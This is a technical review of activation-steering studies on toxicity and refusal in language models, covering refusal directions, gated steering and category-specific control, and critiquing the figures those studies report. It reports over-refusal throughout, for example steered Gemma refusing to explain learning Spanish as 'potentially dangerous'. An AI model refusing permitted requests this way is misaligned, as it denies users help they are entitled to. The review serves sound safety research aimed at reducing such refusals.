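In *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) identified toxic tokens from each model's own toxic output rather than from a fixed word list. They had each model continue 2,000 prompts and scored the continuations with a toxicity classifier. They then removed or masked one token at a time and counted a token as toxic if this lowered the score by at least 0.5.

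For each toxic token y, the method computes the gradient of the token's log-probability with respect to the last layer's activation. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the activation would make the token likelier fastest. Because the model scores tokens by dot products, it has a simple form:

g = e_y − Σ p_t e_t

Here p_t is the model's probability for token t, so g is the toxic token's vector minus the average vector of the tokens the model expects. Singh and colleagues rescale the gradients to equal length and use singular value decomposition to find the 1,024 directions that capture most of them. During generation, they remove a fraction β of the activation's component in this subspace:

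x' = x − βPx

The classifier scores whole continuations, so context can influence which tokens count as toxic, but the resulting directions still depend on the vectors of individual words. A threat conveyed by a whole sentence might contain no single token that lowers the score by 0.5, in which case it would contribute nothing to the directions.

In Mistral 7B, the method reduced the average Detoxify score from 0.504 to 0.314, while perplexity rose from 7.7 to 9.2. In a fine-tuned version of Mistral, the reduction in toxicity was similar, but perplexity rose more, from 9.0 to 12.2. Average accuracy on seven question-answering and reasoning tests changed by less than half a percentage point in both models.

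The method had almost no effect on GPT-2 Medium, where toxicity went from 0.543 to 0.539. Singh and colleagues suggest that small models lack the capacity for this kind of control. A simpler explanation is that GPT-2 Medium's activations have exactly 1,024 entries, so a subspace of 1,024 dimensions is the entire space. Px then equals x, and with the chosen β of 0.1 the method multiplies every activation by 0.9. This makes the model's predictions slightly less confident but leaves the order of the tokens unchanged. GloSS, by contrast, removed only four dimensions from the same model and reduced toxicity from 0.480 to 0.208.

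The number of dimensions in a "toxic subspace" depends heavily on the method. In Mistral 7B, GloSS removed 45 dimensions and reduced toxicity by 36%, with a 6% rise in perplexity. The gradient method used 1,024 dimensions and reduced toxicity by 38%, with a 19% rise in perplexity. The comparison is rough because the two studies scored continuations of different lengths, but the extra dimensions don't seem to have reduced toxicity much further.

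The gradient method, like DAPI, worked better with a gate. When a classifier limited steering to tokens likely to be toxic, toxicity in Mistral 7B fell further, to 0.286, and perplexity was 8.6 rather than 9.2.

### Missing category tests

None of these subspace studies reports results by category, such as threats or slurs, although their scorer could have provided some. *@GrokSet* (2026), a study of exchanges with a chatbot on social media, used Detoxify to label comments as obscene, threatening, insulting or attacking an identity. The subspace studies also don't compare their subspaces with a set of category vectors. Because each method removes its whole subspace in the same way, an operator can't use it to suppress threats while allowing profanity.

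The 2026 GloSS paper includes sample outputs for three kinds of prompt. One prompt starts a news-style report in which a woman says that a man "shoved his hand" somewhere. Five of the six unedited models went on to describe a sexual assault. After editing, five of the six wrote about him reaching for her phone, wallet or other belongings instead. The scores fell sharply, but by the standard used for over-refusal the change was needless, because a factual account of an assault is not abusive text, and a journalist or a victim would have good reason to want one.

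The remaining edited model, Qwen3 4B, wrote that the man had put his hand into the woman's chest and pulled out a heart. Detoxify gave this a toxicity score of 0.002. A separate measure of violence might have detected it. The automatic judge in *CircuitSteer* counts threats of physical harm as toxic, and profanity only when it accompanies an attack, but even this definition might not cover a violent scene that threatens nobody.

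## Steering refusal: many directions with one effect

The steering experiments on toxic text rarely compared categories of harm, but research on refusal does so more directly. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* treated all harmful requests as one group. Joad and colleagues instead estimated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, and steered Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B along each of them. The directions differ, but steering along almost any of them makes the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless.

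### Eleven kinds of refusal

Six of the directions concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics and unqualified professional advice. Four concern requests that a model can't properly answer because they are incomplete, have no definite answer, need an ability the model lacks, or treat the model as a person. The last direction, from XSTest, is labeled "over-refusal", but it contrasts unsafe prompts with safe ones, so it is closer to a direction for harmful requests.

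Each direction is the difference between the model's mean activations on 32 prompts that call for a refusal and on 32 harmless ones, taken at a token just before the model's reply. When Joad and colleagues drew new samples of prompts for the same kind of refusal, the average cosines between the resulting directions were 0.97 to 0.99. Directions for different kinds of refusal typically have cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, so sampling noise explains little of the difference between them.

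| Directions compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| Safety with safety | 0.77 |
| Non-safety with non-safety | 0.64 |
| Safety with non-safety | 0.47 |
| XSTest with safety | 0.55 |
| XSTest with non-safety | 0.12 |

Most of the low cosines involve refusals unrelated to harm, and the directions for hate speech and help with crimes have a cosine of 0.92. These results are therefore weak evidence that each category of harm has its own refusal direction.

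The cosine of 0.47 between safety and non-safety refusals is not evidence of a shared refusal component, because these ten directions all use the same harmless prompts, which alone could produce cosines near 0.5. The XSTest direction, which doesn't use those prompts, is nearly orthogonal to the non-safety directions.

### Steering at different strengths

The steering test used 200 prompts in four equal groups: harmful prompts that the unsteered model refused, harmful prompts that it answered, and the same two groups for harmless prompts. Refusal and over-refusal should therefore both start at 50%. In the main results for Gemma, steering raised refusal to 92–100% and over-refusal to 93–100%. Most directions did much the same in Llama and Qwen, although the one for incomplete requests had little effect in Qwen.

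When a model refuses nearly everything, the effects of different steering directions on refusal can differ only slightly. Joad and colleagues also report results for weaker steering in an appendix. The table averages their Gemma results over the six safety directions and the four non-safety ones.

| Strength | Safety: refusal | Safety: over-refusal | Non-safety: refusal | Non-safety: over-refusal |
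|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 24% | 93% | 22% |
| 30 | 98% | 65% | 94% | 39% |
| 60 | 100% | 99% | 97% | 63% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 93% |

At strength 30, over-refusal ranges from 38% for three of the non-safety directions to 82% for unqualified advice. But the non-safety directions at strength 60 give almost the same pair of rates as the safety directions at strength 30, so they seem to produce the same trade-off at about twice the strength.

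The baseline for these results is unclear. Over-refusal at strength 10 was 20% to 29%, well below the 50% that the unsteered model should show. Steering towards refusal should not halve over-refusal, so the appendix may use different prompts. Refusal of harmful prompts was already near its ceiling at strength 10, which leaves little room for differences.

Llama provides a better test because its refusal rate was further from 100%. Without steering, it refused 44% of the harmful prompts and 26% of the harmless ones in the appendix. At strength 1, both groups of directions raised refusal of harmless prompts to about 31%, but the safety directions raised refusal of harmful prompts to 58% and the non-safety directions to only 51%. The safety directions may therefore be slightly more selective. However, the gap is small for a sample of 100 harmful prompts, and the published accuracy figures don't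 match these rates, so at least one set of numbers contains an error.

In Llama, the four directions for particular harms (hate speech, crime, inappropriate topics, and advice) had similar effects even at a moderate strength of 1. Refusal was between 56% and 60% for all four, and over-refusal was between 30% and 33%.

However, Joad and colleagues don't break down the steered refusals by kind of request. Steering along the hate-speech direction might raise refusals of hateful requests more than refusals of criminal ones, and the overall rate would not show it. Their finding therefore doesn't rule out some control over individual categories.

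The rates also depend on what counts as a refusal. The WildGuard classifier agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 89.5% of replies to XSTest. Some of the disputed replies asked for more information, such as what food a friend likes, before recommending a restaurant. Steering along the direction for incomplete requests encourages such replies, so some of the over-refusals it causes may be needless questions.

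### Why different directions can have the same effect

A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose a later part of the network computes a refusal score w·x from the activation x, and the model refuses when the score exceeds a threshold T. Steering along v changes the score to

w·(x + αv) = w·x + α(w·v)

Steering adds the same amount, α(w·v), for every prompt, so it has the same effect as lowering the threshold by that amount. Any direction with a positive w·v has this effect, and the directions differ only in how strongly the operator must apply them.

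Even perpendicular directions can have the same effect. If w is (0.71, 0.71), adding 10 units along either (1, 0) or (0, 1) raises the refusal score by 7.1. A direction whose cosine with w is half as large must be added at twice the strength to have the same effect, which would explain the pattern in Gemma.

The threshold model also explains why over-refusal rises. Suppose refusal scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 3 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones. With a threshold of 2, the language model refuses 84% of harmful prompts and 2% of harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to 1 raises these rates to 98% and 16%, and lowering it to 0 raises them to 99.9% and 50%. Steering along any of the directions moves the rates through these same pairs.

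A shared trade-off is therefore weak evidence about how a model represents harm. It would appear even if threats and slurs had perpendicular directions, as long as both contributed to one refusal score. In that case, an operator could improve the trade-off only by varying the steering strength from prompt to prompt, as a gate does.

In real models, some directions give better trade-offs than others. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a direction by gradient descent instead of taking a difference of means. On XSTest, their direction produced more refusals of harmful prompts at any given rate of over-refusal. So how researchers estimate a refusal direction can matter, even if the kind of harm they estimate it from makes little difference.

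### What changes is the wording

Joad and colleagues found that the directions differ mainly in how they make a model refuse. They steered along each direction on 25 harmful prompts and had a language model sort the refusals by the reason given. When they steered Gemma along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, it cited its lack of abilities in every refusal. With the direction for incomplete requests, it treated the prompt as unclear in 76% of refusals.

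For the four directions tied to particular harms, the main reason given for refusing in all three models was that the request was unsafe or unethical. The refusals differed between harms only in the details. For example, when Joad and colleagues steered along the direction for unqualified advice and asked how to steal from an old lady, the refusal also included a statement that the model was not a lawyer.

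The directions might reflect the topics of the prompts rather than the reasons for refusing. To check, Joad and colleagues had a language model rewrite the prompts behind several directions to keep their topics but call for a different kind of refusal. They then estimated new directions from the rewritten prompts and steered Gemma with them. After they rewrote the safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, refusals citing its abilities rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. In the other five tests, the number giving the intended reason changed by no more than 7.

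The experiment therefore only weakly supports their conclusion that the directions mainly track the reason for refusing. They also compared steering along the new directions with the unsteered model. Comparing it with steering along the original directions would have separated the effect of the rewriting from the effect of steering itself.

In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) measured the change in wording more precisely. They took 10 prompts that Gemma 2 9B already tended to refuse, all asking the model about itself, such as a request for its system prompt (the hidden instructions from its developer). They then added a direction computed from harmful and neutral prompts to the model's activations. A strength of 1 moves the activation along this direction by the average distance between the two groups.

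| Strength | Safety-related phrases per 100 tokens |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.55 |
| 0.5 | 3.95 |
| 1.0 | 7.11 |
| 1.5 | 9.50 |
| 2.0 | 10.37 |

Random directions of the same size gave rates between 1.13 and 2.16. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, but now described harmless questions about its instructions as harmful. The median rose from 1.02 to 11.32, so a few unusual replies don't explain the change. However, Khindkar and Povarova counted phrases from a fixed list that includes "I cannot provide", so part of the increase may reflect a more formulaic style rather than more talk of harm.

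The reverse intervention took a direction for questions about the model and added it to harmful requests. Phrases such as "as an AI" rose from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens. Khindkar and Povarova describe this effect as about ten times weaker than that of the original intervention, but the increase is about a third as large. The two measurements also use different phrase lists, so the effect sizes are hard to compare.

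They found a similar split when they steered Gemma on ordinary questions, using features associated with each kind of refusal. Features for harmful requests made Gemma refuse 8 of 50 harmless questions, and features for questions about Gemma itself made it refuse 7. Random features caused no refusals in 150 trials. With the harm features, Gemma declined to explain how to learn Spanish because learning a language was "potentially dangerous". With the features for questions about itself, it said it was a language model and couldn't personally learn.

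In the threshold model, only the component of a steering direction along w changes the refusal score, and therefore whether the model refuses. The rest can still change the wording. This would explain how different directions can have nearly the same effect on refusal rates but quite different effects on wording.

### Shared and specific features

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for a common mechanism. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that approximates an activation as a sum of a few features, chosen from a set of thousands:

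x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_n d_n

Each d_j is the direction of a feature, and z_j is how active that feature is. Most z_j are zero for any one token. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as requests for illegal content, which makes them easier to interpret than the activation as a whole.

To find features related to a kind of refusal, they scored each feature by

score = share of refused harmful prompts on which it is active − share of answered harmless prompts on which it is active

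A feature active on 28 of 32 refused prompts and 4 of 32 answered ones would score 0.75. For each kind of refusal, the researchers averaged the directions of the ten highest-scoring features and steered along that average. Strong steering again increased both refusal and over-refusal, though less for some kinds of refusal than others.

Moderate steering with these features was more selective. At half the maximum strength in Gemma, the hate-speech features raised refusal from the expected 50% to 73%, but over-refusal only to 56%. The features for inappropriate topics raised refusal to 77%, with over-refusal at 49%. Across all 11 kinds, refusal rose by 8 to 39 percentage points, and over-refusal usually rose too, with changes ranging from −1 to 21 points.

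Joad and colleagues attribute the common effect to a core of features that all kinds of refusal share, alongside other features specific to a style or subject. They listed the 1,000 highest-scoring features for each of the 11 kinds and report that between 878 and 893 features, depending on the layer, appear in every list. These numbers can't be right, because some pairs of lists share fewer than 800 features, and any feature in all 11 lists must also be shared by every pair.

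The lists may be too long for their overlap to be strong evidence of a core, even though any two share more than 700 of their 1,000 features. Khindkar and Povarova used an autoencoder of the same size as Joad and colleagues, at one of the same layers of Gemma, with about 91 active features per token. Joad and colleagues took only one token from each prompt, so many of the 1,000 places on each list may have gone to features that were never active. These features all score zero, and if the software breaks ties in a fixed order, it will put the same ones on every list.

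The specific features are more informative about kinds of harm. In the hate-speech prompts, GPT-4 labelled one feature as ridicule, another as harassment and veiled threats, and a third as anonymous threats and smears. A model may therefore separate threats from ridicule even when both lead to the same refusal. The labels are only a rough guide, because GPT-4 saw prompts from only one set for each label, so a label may describe the set as much as the feature. For example, it labelled one of the supposedly shared features as harmful public messages in one set and as requests for unsupported formats in another.

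Experiments that remove refusal directions separately suggest that different kinds of refusal share much, but not all, of their structure. In the study by Joad and colleagues, a direction estimated from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal affected refusals much more broadly than most directions estimated from a single kind. However, removing a safety direction left many non-safety refusals in place.

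### How many dimensions refusal needs

If the directions share so much, one dimension might be enough to control refusal. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, using subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. They call a behaviour *t-dimensionally steerable* if control improves up to t dimensions and hardly improves after that. Control means both inducing the behaviour by adding directions and suppressing it by removing them, while keeping the text coherent.

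For refusals of harmful requests, one dimension was enough in both models, and more dimensions brought little improvement. But when the experiment added a direction, it measured success by the share of harmless questions the model then refused. A high score therefore shows that one direction can cause a lot of over-refusal, not that it can separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The harmful prompts also formed a single group, so the experiment did not test control over each kind of harm.

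By contrast, even five dimensions did not give reliable control over what Wang and colleagues call general refusal, in which the model is instructed to refuse every request. In Llama, adding directions stopped improving control after about three dimensions, and removing them had little effect. In Qwen, removing them changed the refusals but made the text less coherent. The subspace for safety refusals had little effect on general refusals in either model.

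General refusal may need many dimensions, or the result may come from how Wang and colleagues found the directions. They used activations at the end of harmful and harmless prompts for safety refusals, but at the end of complete replies, some refusing and some helpful, for general refusals. Directions from the end of a reply may reflect what a finished refusal looks like rather than what makes a model start one. Using the same token position for both kinds of refusal would help distinguish these explanations.

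Wang and colleagues also report that several distinct directions control safety refusals equally well. They compared clustering, singular value decomposition and principal component analysis. In one dimension, clustering gives the ordinary difference of means, and singular value decomposition often gives nearly the same direction, so success with both does not show that the directions are distinct. Principal component analysis leaves out the average difference, which may be why it worked less well in Llama. Its success in Qwen is better evidence of a second direction.

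Wollschläger and colleagues looked for additional directions more directly. They trained sets of perpendicular directions b₁, …, b_n so that every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_n b_n, with every λ_i ≥ 0

would control refusal. These combinations form a *cone*. A cone differs from a subspace because it excludes negative multiples, which would push the model away from refusal. In two dimensions, with b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone covers the quarter of the plane where both coordinates are positive.

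They found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Control became less reliable as the number of dimensions grew, especially in the smaller Qwen models. These cones are consistent with the finding that one dimension is enough, because in the threshold model every direction at less than 90 degrees to w raises the refusal score. A single score can therefore produce a cone with many dimensions.

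The training method also encouraged directions with the same effect, because Wollschläger and colleagues trained all of them to produce the same target replies, which they had generated with the ordinary difference-of-means direction. They acknowledge that the shared targets may have kept the method from finding fully distinct mechanisms. They did not design any of the directions for a particular kind of harm, so the dimensions of a five-dimensional cone do not correspond to five categories of harm.

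Removing one of two perpendicular directions weakened the other in later layers, so both may feed the same later computation. But Wollschläger and colleagues also found directions that influence refusal while barely affecting one another. More than one mechanism therefore probably produces refusal, even though a single direction is often enough to trigger it.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

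A model has to detect that a request is harmful before it can refuse for that reason. Zhao and colleagues propose that these two steps appear at different token positions. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes slightly later because chat software adds a few formatting tokens after the instruction.

Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal by using the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests it answered and harmless ones it refused. They located the activations of refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones, then checked which of these two clusters the mistakes were closer to.

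| Request | At the end of the instruction | At the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but answered | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to answered harmless requests |
| Harmless, but refused | Closer to answered harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

The activations group by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and, a few tokens later, by whether the model is about to refuse. A model can therefore refuse a request even when its activations at the earlier position resemble those for harmless requests.

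Steering harmless requests along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse, so refusal rates can't distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues designed the *reply inversion test* to tell them apart. After each instruction, they added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

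The evidence for the harmfulness direction is strong, because steering along it made "No" less likely. A direction that merely encouraged negative or refusing language should have made "No" more likely. The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker. The answer may have stayed at "No" because the model's judgement had not changed, or because the direction makes words like "No" more likely. In a forum discussion, a reader pointed out that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction may act at this shallow level, by producing the words a model normally uses to refuse.

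The refusal direction may not be entirely uniform either. Joad and colleagues computed one direction by comparing refused and answered harmful requests, and another by comparing refused and answered harmless ones, both near the end of the prompt in Gemma. Each comparison is between groups that differ in refusal but not in harmfulness. The two directions had an average cosine of only 0.28, though they should nearly coincide if refusal had a single direction. They share no baseline that could raise the cosine. Noise is unlikely to explain the low value, because repeated estimates of each direction had average cosines of 0.77 or more. Mistaken refusals may therefore differ internally from justified ones, which would make it easier to reduce over-refusal separately.

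Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal to build a detector called Latent Guard. It classifies a request by which cluster the model's activation at the end of the instruction falls in, regardless of how the model then responds. On persuasive jailbreak prompts for Qwen 2, it was correct 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. All those prompts were harmful, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Zhao and colleagues also report that Latent Guard recognised many of the harmless requests that models had wrongly refused, which is better evidence that it can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. It still needs to be tested on closely matched prompts, where other harm directions have blocked most of the harmless requests.

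*HARC* (2026) fine-tunes a model to link its harmfulness and refusal directions more closely, so that a jailbreak is less able to suppress them. This should help most when a model detects harm correctly but fails to refuse. If the harmfulness signal is wrong, a closer link could instead make the model refuse more harmless requests.

The finding most relevant to the choice between shared and separate directions is that harmfulness directions vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. Joad and colleagues' results fit the finding about refusal. They measured near the end of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues locate refusal, and found cosines between 0.73 and 0.92 among their directions for hate speech, crime, inappropriate topics and advice. The baseline these directions share may have raised the cosines somewhat.

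Park and colleagues measured harmfulness at the end of the instruction and found category-specific parts that changed a model's judgement of harm. Maruyama and Pace also found that harm directions stay distinct through training. These studies used different models, prompts and baselines, so we can't tell from them how much the directions converge between the end of the instruction and the end of the prompt. A direct test would use matched prompts to estimate a direction for each harm at both positions. If the cosines between these directions were clearly higher at the end of the prompt, steering at the end of the instruction would probably give better control over individual categories, and steering at the end of the prompt would mostly change whether the model refuses at all.

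## Reducing over-refusal with category-specific control

### Refusal tokens

Operators often want fewer refusals on some subjects but not on others. A poison helpline needs a model that answers questions about overdoses, but has no reason to accept more requests for help with fraud. One approach is to fine-tune the model to begin every reply with a special token that marks the reply as an answer or a refusal. With *categorical refusal tokens*, each kind of refusal has its own token.

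The model computes a probability for every possible next token before it writes one, so the operator can adjust refusals without retraining. For example, the operator can allow a refusal only when the refusal token's probability exceeds a threshold, chosen to give an acceptable rate of false refusals on test prompts. With a single refusal token, raising the threshold reduces refusals of every kind. The method's developers report that using a separate token for each kind lets them control each one independently.

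That independence could fail for prompts that fit several categories. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.45 to the refusal token for violence, 0.35 to the one for illegal activity and 0.20 to answering. If the operator blocks the violence token and rescales the rest, the illegal-activity token rises to 0.64 and answering to only 0.36, so the model will probably still refuse, but with the illegal-activity token.

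Whether category-specific control helps also depends on what triggers the needless refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to safety training that pairs harmful requests with refusals. Models learn to refuse in response to cues in those requests, and some of the cues are harmless. If the cues differ between subjects, such as "kill" for violence and "white powder" for drugs, an operator could correct them separately. Category-specific control would help less with a phrase like "give me step-by-step instructions", which could trigger refusals on any subject.

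### Steering towards or away from refusal

Steering can also target refusals on one subject. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2026) reduced refusals on politically sensitive topics in models including an 80-billion-parameter version of Qwen. They report that the models still refused harmful requests.

Alagharu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *From Refusal Tokens to Refusal Control*, extended this idea to several categories at once. They started from a version of Llama 3 8B already trained with categorical refusal tokens, and found that this training had produced separable directions for the categories. To extract these directions, they appended a category's refusal token to prompts, recorded activations at the final token and computed a steering vector v_c for each category. Their documentation gives violence, illegal activity and self-harm as example categories.

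A linear probe then classifies each prompt as harmful or harmless, which sets the sign of the steering:

x' = x + αv_c if the probe classifies the prompt as harmful

x' = x − αv_c if the probe classifies the prompt as harmless

This gate is two-way, so it can both push the model towards refusal and remove refusals that the original model would have made. Most gates can only push towards refusal or do nothing, so at best they leave existing over-refusal unchanged.

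The other version merges the category directions into one intervention. It first *whitens* the activations, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. In the opening section's example, where the two coordinates had variances of 4 and 1, whitening halves the first coordinate, and a difference of (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 1). This keeps directions with a naturally large spread from dominating the mixture. Alagharu and colleagues then build a set of perpendicular directions from the category vectors and train an operator of the form

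steering vector = U(Vᵀz)

Here z is presumably the whitened activation. Vᵀz reduces it to a few numbers, and U turns those numbers into a steering vector. The operator is "low-rank" because there are far fewer of these numbers than entries in the activation. There is only one intervention, but its direction and strength can vary with the prompt. The training combines a loss for refusal behaviour with a KL penalty, which limits changes to the model's predictions. The trained operator also worked on other models with the same architecture, without further training.

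Alagharu and colleagues report that both versions reduced over-refusal and increased refusals of harmful prompts. A public benchmark listing gives one figure per test for their work but does not show which version produced it.

| Benchmark | Kind of prompt | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest, safe prompts | Harmless | 3.6% |
| CoCoNot, contrast set | Harmless | 1.58% |
| WildJailbreak, benign prompts | Harmless | 1.43% |
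| WildGuard, unharmful prompts | Harmless | 1.06% |
| AdvBench | Harmful | 99.42% |
| CoCoNot, original set | Calls for refusal | 96.1% |
| OR-Bench, toxic prompts | Harmful | 94.66% |
| WildJailbreak, adversarial prompts | Harmful | 89.45% |
| WildGuard, harmful prompts | Harmful | 84.35% |

These may be the best results from either version, so a single system might not achieve all of them. The listing also gives 77.1 for "RR" on the hard part of OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that models often refuse. "RR" could mean response rate, in which case the system answered most of these prompts, or refusal rate, in which case the low figures on the other harmless sets are misleading.

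Refusal rates also depend on how researchers detect a refusal. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) scored the same replies to XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts in two ways. For one model, matching the opening words of each reply against typical refusals gave a refusal rate of 53.5%, while the WildGuard classifier gave 97.5%. For another model, the rates were 69.5% and 91.5%. A gap of a few points between papers may therefore come only from different scoring methods.

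Even accurately measured improvements on both harmful and harmless prompts wouldn't show that the categories helped, because a two-way gate can produce them with one direction. In the threshold model from the previous section, a threshold of 1 led to refusals of 98% of harmful prompts and 16% of harmless ones. Suppose we add a probe that classifies each kind of prompt correctly 95% of the time, regardless of the refusal score. If we raise the score by 1 when the probe classifies a prompt as harmful and lower it by 1 when it classifies a prompt as harmless, the model refuses 99% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones.

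With very strong steering, the model would refuse everything the probe classified as harmful and answer everything else, so the refusal rates would reflect only the probe's classifications. Both published versions start from category directions, so comparing them can't show how well a pooled direction would work with the same probe.

### Making an answer safe without refusing

Refusing is not always the best response to a harmful request. For example, a character in a crime game has to discuss crime and stay in character, even when a player asks for something the developer wants to prevent. *A Simple Yet Effective Method for Non-Refusing Context Relevant Fine-grained Safety Steering* (Ghosh, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) presents SafeSteer, which aims to keep the model on topic while making its answer safe.

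For each category of harm, SafeSteer averages the differences between one layer's activations on harmful and harmless text to get a vector pointing from harmful to harmless. It adds a multiple of this vector at every token in the same layer. Before averaging, an optional pruning step discards the shorter half of the differences, on the assumption that they are noisier. When Ghosh and colleagues asked for the easiest way to win a fight, the unsteered model suggested killing the opponent, while the steered model recommended fighting fair, though the rest of its answer rambled.

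Ghosh and colleagues tested three CatQA categories, computing each vector once with harmless questions that GPT-4 had written to match the category and once with general instructions from Alpaca. Both versions eliminated the unsafe answers in Llama 3 8B, but they affected coherence differently. A separate model scored coherence on a scale that typically runs from 0 to 4.

| Category | Unsafe answers, before and after | Coherence with matched questions | Coherence with general instructions |
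|---|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 87.5% → 0% | 2.45 → 1.44 | 2.72 → 3.54 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 92.5% → 0% | 2.97 → 1.87 | 2.95 → 2.73 |
| Physical harm | 80% → 0% | 2.93 → 1.95 | 2.98 → 2.52 |

The general instructions also did better in Llama 2 7B, where they reduced unsafe answers about physical harm from 80% to 0%, while the matched questions reduced them only to 55%. A general contrast mixes harm, topic and style, which may help steering by also moving the text towards ordinary helpful answers. If so, part of the benefit isn't specific to the category.

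The results are best cases, chosen after trying several layers. The percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 questions per category. With 40 questions, a true unsafe rate of up to about 7% could still produce zero unsafe answers. The unsteered coherence scores for adult content differ by 0.27 between the two columns, though they should be the same because the choice of harmless examples can't affect an unsteered model.

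On a safety-trained chat model, SafeSteer kept answers more helpful than two other steering methods did. For hate speech, the average helpfulness score was 3.46 with SafeSteer, 3.29 without steering and 1.96 with contrastive activation addition (CAA), a standard difference-of-means method. For terrorism and organised crime, SafeSteer scored 3.03, below the unsteered model's 3.30. These comparisons measured text quality but not safety. CAA also computes its vectors from multiple-choice questions, so the two methods differ in more than their use of categories. Because the test prompts were harmful, the scores are weak evidence about over-refusal.

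Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on safety in *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?*. They gave SafeSteer the correct category label for each prompt, an advantage it would not have in normal use. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that Llama 3.1 8B handled safely, with 200 prompts per category.

| Category | Unsteered | CAA | SafeSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 71.5% | 79.0% | 91.0% |
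| Drugs | 60.5% | 85.0% | 71.5% |
| Financial crime | 62.5% | 86.5% | 79.0% |
| Privacy | 77.0% | 94.0% | 90.5% |
| Self-harm | 86.5% | 89.5% | 89.0% |
| Sexual content | 88.5% | 90.5% | 75.5% |
| Violence | 60.5% | 85.5% | 76.0% |
| Average | 72.4% | 87.1% | 81.8% |

The category vectors did better only for hate, and for sexual content they made the model less safe than it was without steering. But CAA also steers harmless prompts, and it scored 85.0% on XSTest, against 96.0% for Wang and colleagues' gated method. They tuned all the methods for the highest average safety on harmful prompts, which favors strong steering regardless of its effect on harmless ones.

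### One refusal direction with a gate

To find out what a gate contributes, we need to hold the direction fixed. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, do this with a single refusal direction r for all harms. AlphaSteer replaces the fixed steering vector with one that depends on the activation:

x' = x + λΔx

The matrix Δ should map activations from harmful prompts to r and activations from harmless prompts to zero. To meet the second condition, Sheng and colleagues collect activations from many harmless prompts and find the directions in which these activations have almost no component. A projection P keeps only those directions. They then use regression to find a matrix M for which MPx is close to r when x is an activation from a harmful prompt, and set Δ = MP.

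Suppose activations have two dimensions and all the harmless ones lie along (1, 0), such as (2, 0) and (3, 0). P removes the first coordinate and keeps the second. A jailbreak prompt with activation (2, 1) becomes (0, 1), which M maps to r. A harmless prompt at (2, 0) becomes (0, 0) and receives no steering. An unusual harmless prompt at (2, 0.1) receives a tenth of r, because the steering is proportional to the second coordinate.

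Sheng and colleagues tested the same direction with and without this gate, using seven kinds of jailbreak on 100 harmful questions, along with the 250 safe prompts from XSTest.

| Model | Version | Jailbreaks resisted | Safe XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Unsteered | 48.0% | 92.4% |
| | Direction without gate | 100% | 4.0% |
| | AlphaSteer | 91.9% | 91.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Unsteered | 20.6% | 97.2% |
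| | Direction without gate | 100% | 71.6% |
| | AlphaSteer | 97.3% | 95.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Unsteered | 24.7% | 82.0% |
| | Direction without gate | 99.4% | 6.0% |
| | AlphaSteer | 98.2% | 79.2% |

The ungated results match Joad and colleagues' finding that refusal directions raise refusal and over-refusal together. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also finds this for refusals due to missing knowledge. The gate keeps most of the protection and removes nearly all the added over-refusal. None of this requires separate categories. The ungated direction was strong enough to stop almost every jailbreak, so a weaker one would have caused fewer needless refusals, but the gap in Llama and Gemma is too large for strength alone to explain.

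AlphaSteer does not reduce the over-refusal that a model already has. With AlphaSteer, Llama answered three fewer safe prompts than it did unsteered, Qwen four fewer and Gemma seven fewer. Reducing existing over-refusal requires steering the model away from refusal on some prompts, as Alagharu and colleagues do.

A gate can also fail on prompts that over-refusal tests don't include. Sheng and colleagues compared AlphaSteer with conditional activation steering (CAST), which adds a refusal direction only when an activation matches a learned condition. With CAST, the three models still answered 76% to 94% of the safe XSTest prompts, but their accuracy on two sets of maths problems fell to zero. Sheng and colleagues attribute the drop to the gate misclassifying the problems as malicious. XSTest measures reactions to alarming wording, so it can miss a gate that responds to an unfamiliar format.

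### Separate categories or a better gate

Comparing a gated category method with an ungated pooled one changes both the gate and the directions. To isolate the benefit of categories, researchers need to keep the gate and replace the category directions with a single pooled direction. Wang and colleagues include this comparison in their tests of CAM-Steer, which uses seven harm categories from BeaverTails.

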